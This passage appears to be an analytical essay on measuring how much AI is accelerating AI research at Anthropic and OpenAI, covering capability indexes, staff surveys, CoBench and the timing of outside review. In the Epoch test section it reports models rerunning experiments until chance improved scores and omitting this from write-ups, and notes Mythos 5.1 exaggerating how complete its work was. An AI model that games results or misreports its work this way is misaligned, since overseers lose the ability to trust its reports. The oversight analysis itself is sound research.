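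Another way to estimate a defined quantity is to ask people what they would trade for AI. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, the agents provide a parallel labor acceleration of about 1.7. These answers are guesses, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on weaker models rather than having no AI at all.

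### How limited computing power holds research back

Redwood converts labor into progress in two steps. It starts with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields:

research pace = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means the serial labor acceleration, and compute means the computing power available for experiments, relative to what the company would otherwise have. The exponents sum to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. Doubling only labor multiplies the pace by about 1.46.

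Redwood then assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which research produces, and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

overall progress = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

With compute held fixed, a labor acceleration of 1.55 makes research 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A labor acceleration of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

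Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three labor exponents to several estimates of labor acceleration. The last row shows the result of mistaking Anthropic's eightfold growth in merged code for an eightfold labor acceleration.

| Labor acceleration | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
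|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (staff estimate, taken literally) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 8 (code output, misread as labor) | 1.58 | 2.43 | 3.19 |

With the middle exponent, the mistake in the last row would make it look as if Anthropic's rate of progress had more than doubled, whereas Kwa's estimate from the same code gives a factor of 1.4. The result depends just as much on the exponent. If staff were four times as effective, Anthropic's rate of progress would have doubled with an exponent of 0.7, but with an exponent of 0.3 they would have to be about 21 times as effective for it to double.

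The production function also gives a rough check on the other answer from OpenAI's researchers. If agents make up for losing 30% of a team's compute, then labor^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, which implies a labor acceleration of about 1.3. As expected, this is lower than the 1.7 from the headcount question, because it takes more than a 1.3-fold increase in people to match a 1.3-fold increase in speed. Both figures are far below four, though they come from a different company with different models.

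Holding compute fixed may understate AI's effect, because models can also reduce the compute that experiments need. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos Preview sped up a language model training program about 52-fold. A company's own training code is presumably already much better optimized. But if AI cut the compute needed for experiments by even 25%, a labor acceleration of 1.55 would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2.

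### Would doubling progress take a fortyfold uplift?

Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or an uplift of about fortyfold. If progress is uplift raised to some power, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Under Redwood's formula, a fortyfold labor acceleration would instead make progress 5.4 times as fast. Redwood adds that under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling progress would take about an eightfold acceleration.

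The two sides may mean different things by uplift. Redwood says Anthropic's claim would be fair if it meant only that progress might double once staff answer 40 in a similar poll. But if staff always overstated their acceleration by the same factor, a reported 40 would mean a true acceleration of about 15, based on Redwood's guess that a reported 4 meant 1.55. Under Redwood's formula, an acceleration of 15 would still more than triple the pace of progress, so this kind of exaggeration can't explain the whole disagreement.

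They may also disagree about how well faster staff can make up for limited compute. In Redwood's production function, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, and more labor always helps. If the elasticity were 0.55 and the other assumptions stayed the same, making staff four times as fast would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and making them forty times as fast would make it about twice as fast. No amount of labor could make progress more than 2.1 times as fast. Redwood accepts that its formula may fail for very large increases in labor, but expects it to hold roughly for increases of less than thirtyfold.

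Diminishing returns could also explain some of the gap. Redwood calculates the speedup at a single moment and leaves out how discoveries get harder to make over time, while Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. Suppose this year's algorithmic progress takes 100 units of research and next year's would take 200. To make both years' progress in one year, the company would need 300 units, which is three times its normal research rather than twice. With Redwood's exponent, that requires a labor acceleration of 7.4 instead of 3.5.

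Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these explains. METR's October figures, a self-reported uplift of about twelvefold and a roughly doubled rate of improvement, don't settle the matter either. Raising a twelvefold uplift to the power of 0.19 gives a 1.6-fold speedup in progress, while Redwood's formula gives a 2.9-fold speedup. The doubling falls between them, but the staff may have exaggerated their uplift, AI didn't cause all of the acceleration, and AI was already helping somewhat a year earlier.

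### Working back from faster progress

A company can also first measure how fast its models improve and then ask what caused any acceleration. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

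Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model so that the predicted scores best fit the actual ones. Because all the benchmarks are on the same scale, models can be compared even if they were tested on different ones. A model that gets half of a hard benchmark right ranks above one that gets half of an easy benchmark right.

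Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time. It fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model, called the breakpoint, and another to the scores from there on. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures lists the slopes that give the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
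|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Anthropic includes only models that advanced its own frontier, so the fit has few points. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on one jump over two months. The ratio would have been about 3.5 instead of 4.3 if Mythos Preview had scored two points lower, and about 2.1 if Anthropic had announced it two months later with its actual score.

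Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, it is hard to tell how far above the benchmark's level it is. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's score varied widely.

Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones it regularly tracks, and Forecasting AI Futures suggests the company may optimize its models more for those. That could make its models' progress look faster than it would on Epoch's public index.

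Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if capabilities aren't improving faster, AI can't be speeding up their progress. This is sensible, but it can fail if discoveries are getting harder to make. In that case, AI could be speeding up research considerably while the trend stays straight, because the trend would have flattened without AI.

### Who gets credit for the bend

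Anthropic concluded that the jump to Mythos Preview came from human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but can't publish the details without revealing sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more information, so the claim has had some outside scrutiny, but the public can't check it.

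Interviews are better for finding out who had an idea than for measuring how much sooner it worked because of AI. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks developing an idea and would need eight weeks to test it by hand. If AI cuts the testing to three weeks, the work takes five weeks instead of ten, even though the idea is entirely human. The researcher might truthfully credit people with the advance, and might not notice how much time AI saved. Anthropic asked about assistance in general, which should catch the obvious cases, but many small savings are easy to overlook.

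OpenAI's staff described a similar division of labor. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's data, reports that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training, who refine a model after its main training, said people came up with all the main ideas but the models helped implement them. Some pre-training specialists had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

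Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than made a discovery. This is good evidence that first impressions are exaggerated. But Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

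Anthropic had two other reasons for its conclusion. One was that staff uplift was too small to double progress, but this reason depends on the disputed conversion from staff uplift to progress. The other was that a model's score reflects the help its developers had from earlier models.

The trend in AI scores can also bend sharply without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to more reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That increase is about as large as Anthropic's lowest slope ratio, and it came when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

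### Separating AI from people and compute

METR (2026) points out that estimating AI's contribution to an acceleration also requires estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. Redwood's formula can illustrate this. Suppose a company's overall progress doubles, which requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, and the company has 1.5 times as many staff and twice as much compute for experiments as its usual growth would have given it. If having 1.5 times as many staff helps as much as making the staff 1.5 times as fast, these two changes alone make research 1.7 times as fast. AI then has to account for the remaining factor of about 1.46, which takes a labor acceleration of 2.0.

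If the company ignored the extra staff and compute, it would conclude that AI had made its people 5.3 times as effective. The result is also sensitive to input errors. If compute for experiments were three times its expected level instead of twice, the estimated labor acceleration from AI would fall to about 1.4. The estimate of AI's effect also includes the effects of everything the company fails to measure, such as an unusually good human idea.

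OpenAI has similarly attributed some of its faster progress to automation, but without publishing a calculation. It tracks how well its models predict text they haven't seen, which it considers the best guide to progress in pre-training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, this measure began improving much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The measure doesn't become too easy, as benchmarks can, but outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's explanation of why it improved faster.

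### A jump or a steeper trend

Mythos Preview's high score could mean that Anthropic's models had started improving faster, or that they had made a single jump and would then continue at the old pace. One new model isn't enough evidence to tell which. Forecasting AI Futures estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose by about eight points in two months. At the old pace it would have risen by about 2.6 points, so the extra gain equals roughly four months of progress at that pace.

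The models released after Mythos Preview fit a one-time upward shift better than a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7 scored almost exactly on the old trend line. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview scored above the trend because it was larger. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was on the expected trend line and still well below the company's engineers at AI research and development.

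Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because the company announced the two models only nine days apart. Mythos 5 is a better test because it came two months later, but that is still little time for faster research to affect a finished model.

A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend in a comparison of whole years. If scores normally rise by 15.7 points a year, a year with an extra 5.4 points will seem about a third faster, even if the slope is the same before and after the jump. A jump of that size is too small to double the apparent rate by itself, but it could account for part of a doubling.

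OpenAI's figures show that usage can grow much faster than measured progress. According to the Russian summary, the working time of OpenAI's agents grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the whole industry since September 2024. The indexes and periods differ, so the 17% difference isn't an exact measure of how much AI sped up OpenAI, but it is far smaller than the growth in agents' working time. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with growth in code and experiments.

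### Heavy use without new ideas

Models may be much better at writing code than at finding something new to try, which would help explain the gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip) and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, all without internet access.

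Epoch compared the models' methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In reinforcement learning on code, a model usually learns only whether its attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method, in which the model also uses feedback such as error messages to teach itself what went wrong.

Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% once Epoch adjusted for training time, and even that seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

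Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, much as Mythos Preview had done in Anthropic's example. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People would therefore have to check such work carefully.

Implementing good ideas was also an obstacle. Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build the published method and gave up after several failed experiments.

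Several months before these failures, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people had worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with an older Claude model. The same model can therefore speed up researchers who know what they want but still fail when it has to find a new method alone.

Epoch's test covers only one invention, and it compares the models with a published success that many human projects with the same budget would have failed to match. The models also worked alone, whereas a company's researchers can choose the ideas and stop unpromising experiments. The test is therefore better evidence against full automation than against a large speedup.

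A second test had similar results on more open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Those authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that possible bias doesn't explain why the agents abandoned good ideas on poor evidence.

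Models do better when they can easily check their progress. External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem with a clear score and quick feedback. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. How much AI speeds up progress may therefore depend on how much of a company's research has similarly clear scores and quick feedback, and neither code share nor usage logs measure that.

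## What can be known when a release decision is made

A developer has to decide what to do with a new model before most of the evidence about its effect on research exists. There is no usage data until staff have the model, and any speedup in progress appears only in later models. The table shows when each kind of evidence on Claude Mythos Preview became available.

| Date in 2026 | Event | New evidence |
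|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Anthropic reviews an early version for 24 hours | Short tests of whether the model behaves as intended |
| 24 February | Staff begin using the early version | Usage logs, code counts and first impressions |
| March | 130 employees answer a poll | Self-reported uplift |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and gives selected partners access | Benchmark scores and outside testers' findings |
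| June | Anthropic reports on Mythos 5 | A first hint of the effect on later models |
| 5 November | METR reviews the company's August risk report | An outside judgment on the models of mid-July |

When Anthropic published its conclusion in April, it had six weeks of usage data, some of it from earlier versions of the model. By then it had already made a more important decision, to deploy the model internally. The risk from automated research begins at that point, because a model can speed up a company's research as soon as staff start using it, whether or not customers ever get it.

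Anthropic now reviews models before that point too. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, describes this review as much shorter than the one before release. The review consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and most of its evidence comes from older versions of the model. Anthropic first gave one internal model, which it calls Model 2, a limited deployment under tighter controls. This limits the damage a bad model could do, but fewer people then produce usage data.

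### Looking backward and looking forward

In April, Anthropic used this delay to argue that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The AECI, Anthropic's index of model capability, had begun rising faster with that model. But a model's score reflects how fast the company was working while it built the model, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Anthropic concluded that even if AI had caused the faster rise, Mythos Preview was not the model responsible. The threshold concerns the new model's effect on the development of its successors, which nobody had yet observed.

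Redwood Research replied that this reasoning seems backward. If weaker models had already sped up research enough to bend the trend, a stronger model should speed it up even more. If the earlier models had made progress 1.5 times as fast, for example, Anthropic would be right that this figure doesn't measure Mythos Preview's effect, but it would be a sensible minimum.

A newer model isn't always better at research work. Mythos 5, for example, did worse than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of internal engineering problems. But staff can keep using the older model for whatever it does better, so a new model should rarely reduce the help they get. Redwood called the flaw minor or moderate. It made little difference to the April verdict, because Anthropic's evidence about the bend came mainly from interviews, in which the bend was credited to human researchers.

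### How long a doubled pace could stay hidden

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the AECI. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 in the system card of 1 September 2026. The increase is 32 points in about 26 months, or 1.2 points a month. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the true score could be 3.8 points lower or 7.0 points higher.

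If the pace of progress doubled, scores would rise above the old trend by 1.2 points a month. After about three months, a new model would score more than 3.8 points above the trend, enough to put its whole confidence interval above it. Ruling out a doubling would take nearly six months, because a model that scores exactly on the trend could really be 7.0 points above it, which is the gap that doubled progress would produce in that time.

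| New pace relative to the old | Months until a score is clearly above the trend | Months until a score on the trend rules out this pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 | 12 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 3 |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration, so the last column matters most. If Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of progress on the day staff got it, the gain by 7 April would have been only about 1.7 points. Even this estimate assumes better research raises scores immediately. If turning the research into a finished model takes three more months, a doubling would take six to nine months to detect.

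These delays are rough estimates. Anthropic tests successive models on many of the same benchmarks, so the difference between two scores is probably more certain than their separate intervals suggest, which would shorten the delay. But a single high score could be a one-time jump, and it takes several more models to tell a jump from a steeper trend. The newest model also tends to have the least certain score. Mythos 5.1's score was apparently based on 46 benchmark results, compared with 97 for Mythos 5, and its interval was about 18% wider.

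In September the index showed no sign of a doubling. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which had come out nearly three months earlier. The old pace would have added about 3.4 points and a doubled pace nearly 7. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had caused a one-time upward shift in the trend. It also acknowledged that its indicators lag, so "we would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration".

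About nine weeks later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The September reading and this estimate are compatible if much of the acceleration was recent or occurred in models that Anthropic had not released.

A delay of several months matters more if AI progress speeds up further AI progress. In the most serious scenario in Anthropic's August report, AI research compounds until a single year brings a thousandfold or much larger "effective scaleup". The report treats a doubled pace as an early warning of that scenario. But if the pace doubled every six months and each doubling took six months to confirm, the company would confirm the first doubling just as the pace reached four times its original level. The company's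 policy also calls for new security and monitoring measures by the time it reaches the threshold, so it has to start work on them well before the index could show that it needs them.

### Models that never come out

Zvi points out that the scores of released models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Zvi thinks adding the unreleased models makes that explanation untenable. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

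Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2, one of these unreleased models, appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress at the usual pace, but it scored 62.8% on the test of internal engineering problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it the usual range of general skills. If so, a general index is a poor way to detect the models most likely to speed up research.

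The same problem came up when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that it had not met the threshold. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* explains that METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Zvi thinks the models are close enough in ability that Anthropic could not be confident in its judgment.

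Anthropic's distinction is logically sound, since a model that a company never releases could double the speed of its research. For the same reason, judging each released model is a poor safeguard. In its September card, Anthropic noted that its assessment of overall acceleration depends less on individual releases than on the trajectory of its research as a whole.

### Asking staff about replacing junior researchers

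Anthropic has asked its staff what a new model could do, to get an answer before later models appear. In February 2026, it surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4) within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have picked it. Even if all 16 employees had picked "unlikely", Anthropic could not have concluded that the risk was very low.

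The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, the stricter safety level under consideration, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be one of the main inputs on whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 employees initially answered higher than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. The follow-up would correct people who had misread the question and answered too high, but not people who had misread it and answered too low. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it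 received only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nonetheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

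Before any follow-up, five of 16 respondents (31%) gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance, and five of 18 (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance. The survey shows no increase, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for each share runs from roughly 10% to more than 50%, so the survey could easily miss a large change in opinion. Respondents may also have raised their standards for what counts as a replacement as they got used to better models.

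METR recommended asking more people, using neutral wording, and letting them give any percentage or at least choose an answer such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each person had used the model. Redwood would prefer a third-party survey of staff, managers and leaders at several AI companies. The respondents would be people who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them carefully, even if they don't represent the whole staff. That should reduce confusion about the question, but people with a strong interest in forecasting AI may expect faster or slower progress than their colleagues do.

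### Agreement based on later evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought the company's report did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It based its agreement largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

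The months of public experience that provide the most reassuring evidence about Opus 4.6 came after Anthropic decided to release it. There was far less public experience with Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, and there is none with a purely internal model, yet these are the models that matter most.

Outside reviews also take time. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview. Its review of the August report covered the models that existed on 15 July and came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. METR's conclusion that the July models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold was therefore useful mainly for judging their successors.

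### A test on problems the company has already solved

Anthropic's CoBench, on which Model 2 did so well, uses problems from the company's own work that its engineers solved, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. The model gets a snapshot of the codebase, logs, internal messages and documents from the time of the problem, and has to find the cause. Another model then compares its answer with the cause the engineers identified, which isn't in the snapshot.

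Anthropic can run this test as soon as a model is ready, without waiting for staff to use it. It expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, which closes about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview's score and 85%.

According to Zvi, the company left problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably out of the test. This keeps the test difficult, but the scores understate how much of the original work a model can do. If Mythos Preview reliably solved half of the original problems, and Model 2 can solve those too, Model 2 would find the cause of about 81% of all the problems.

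Small differences between scores are hard to interpret. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped its investigations earlier. The test also measures only how well a model diagnoses known faults, not whether it can choose a promising research direction. METR found Mythos 5.1 to be below expert level at that kind of judgment.

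A more serious limitation is that a score below 85% is evidence only against full replacement. Suppose again that a task takes ten hours by hand and that trying it with a model first takes one hour. If the model succeeds 62.8% of the time, the task takes 4.7 hours on average, including the failures. An engineer is then more than twice as fast at this task, even though the model scores far below 85%.

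### Judgment from weeks of use

In both April and September, the most important factor in Anthropic's verdict was its staff's experience using the model. The company supported this judgment with examples of failures. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of AI chip. The employee caught four factual errors, some of them after asking the model twice to check its facts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 made fewer reckless mistakes but still stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored some instructions.

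These failures are good evidence that the model couldn't work without supervision. They are weaker evidence about how much it speeds up work, since an employee who has to correct four errors may still finish the tutorial much sooner than they would without the model.

Anthropic argued that dramatically faster AI progress and a model's ability to replace many senior researchers should go together. Many talented people and a great deal of computing power already go into improving AI, so speeding up progress dramatically would take a lot of additional help. A model could provide that much help if it could replace many senior researchers. It could also do so if it were extremely capable in a few core areas, but Anthropic expected its staff to notice this easily.

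METR disagreed in its review of the February report, arguing that progress could become much faster without any model being a full substitute for a researcher if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the overall direction. METR's later findings support this view, as it estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled at a time when Anthropic still judged that its newest released model could not replace its research staff. But not all of that acceleration came from AI, so the estimate doesn't show how much a model can contribute without replacing anyone.

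Outside testers can check the company's impressions before release, but their time is limited. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher and one source it could not disclose. METR gave the model three tasks related to AI research. The model did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress continuously. It performed below expert level on writing an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments.

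METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but would probably speed up researchers more than Mythos Preview did. METR did not estimate by how much, and its task did not include checking Anthropic's verdict on the threshold. Two weeks of testing can therefore show which kinds of work a model is good at, but not how much faster a company will progress by using it.

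Companies also publish examples of what a new model achieved before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model produced in 30 hours. Such examples show that a model can do difficult work, and they are available early. But the company picks them from many attempts, and work that nobody would have done otherwise is the hardest kind to express as a speedup.

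### What the company keeps private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relied on the AECI, CoBench and other evidence, including what the company calls leading indicators of acceleration, which are signs that should change before finished models do. The company redacted many of these indicators from the public version because they are sensitive, so outsiders see mainly the measures that lag the most.

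In September the company still agreed with the report's conclusion that internal use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress but had not dramatically accelerated it. If progress would have slowed to half that rate without AI, then AI was already doubling it. The public documents don't give the company's estimate of the rate without AI.

Confidential review is a partial remedy. METR saw a private version of the August report and much other internal data. The terms of its reviews have also become clearer. In spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way and requested no redactions. For the November review, METR says Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. Such disclosures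 at least let readers tell how much they have to take on trust.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could also have asked for an external review of the August report, but according to Zvi it didn't. A review that happens only on request is a weak check if the people who can request it have seen only the company's own account.

### The same decision at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

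OpenAI was already concerned about fast feedback loops in 2023, when its framework warned that a sudden burst of capability gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). But under one route to the Critical level in OpenAI's current framework, a fivefold speedup counts only after it has lasted several months.

If a generation of model improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it would take four weeks at five times the pace, and OpenAI could go through three more generations in the 12 weeks it might spend confirming that the acceleration was lasting. Requiring several months of evidence prevents a false alarm from a single jump like Mythos Preview, but it makes the threshold unsuitable as an early warning. OpenAI's High level, which compares a model's effect to that of giving every researcher a capable research assistant, could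 give an earlier warning because the company can assess a model's abilities before its successors exist.

Google DeepMind also has one level for a model's ability and another for observed acceleration. A company that relies on the ability level can act earlier, but it may miss acceleration from models that can't replace a whole team.

### Measures that could give earlier warning

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and code share is not one of them. They argue that existing data, mostly benchmark results, may not reflect how much companies automate research or the effects of that automation. For example, benchmarks don't show whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. If AI made capabilities research three times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, safety would fall behind at an increasing rate, but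 the amount of AI-written code could be equally high in both fields.

METR suggested two more direct indicators to Anthropic: spending on the various inputs to AI research, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. A company could measure efficiency regularly with small training runs instead of waiting for its next big model.

Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, and the pace then doubles, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year. It would be about 15% above the old trend after six weeks and 32% above it after three months. A company that could measure efficiency to within 15% might notice a doubling of the pace in about six weeks, compared with three to six months for the AECI. However, improvements in small training runs don't always carry over to large ones, and a faster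 trend in efficiency would not show whether AI or people had caused it. Efficiency figures could also help competitors, so a company would probably share them only with reviewers who keep them confidential.
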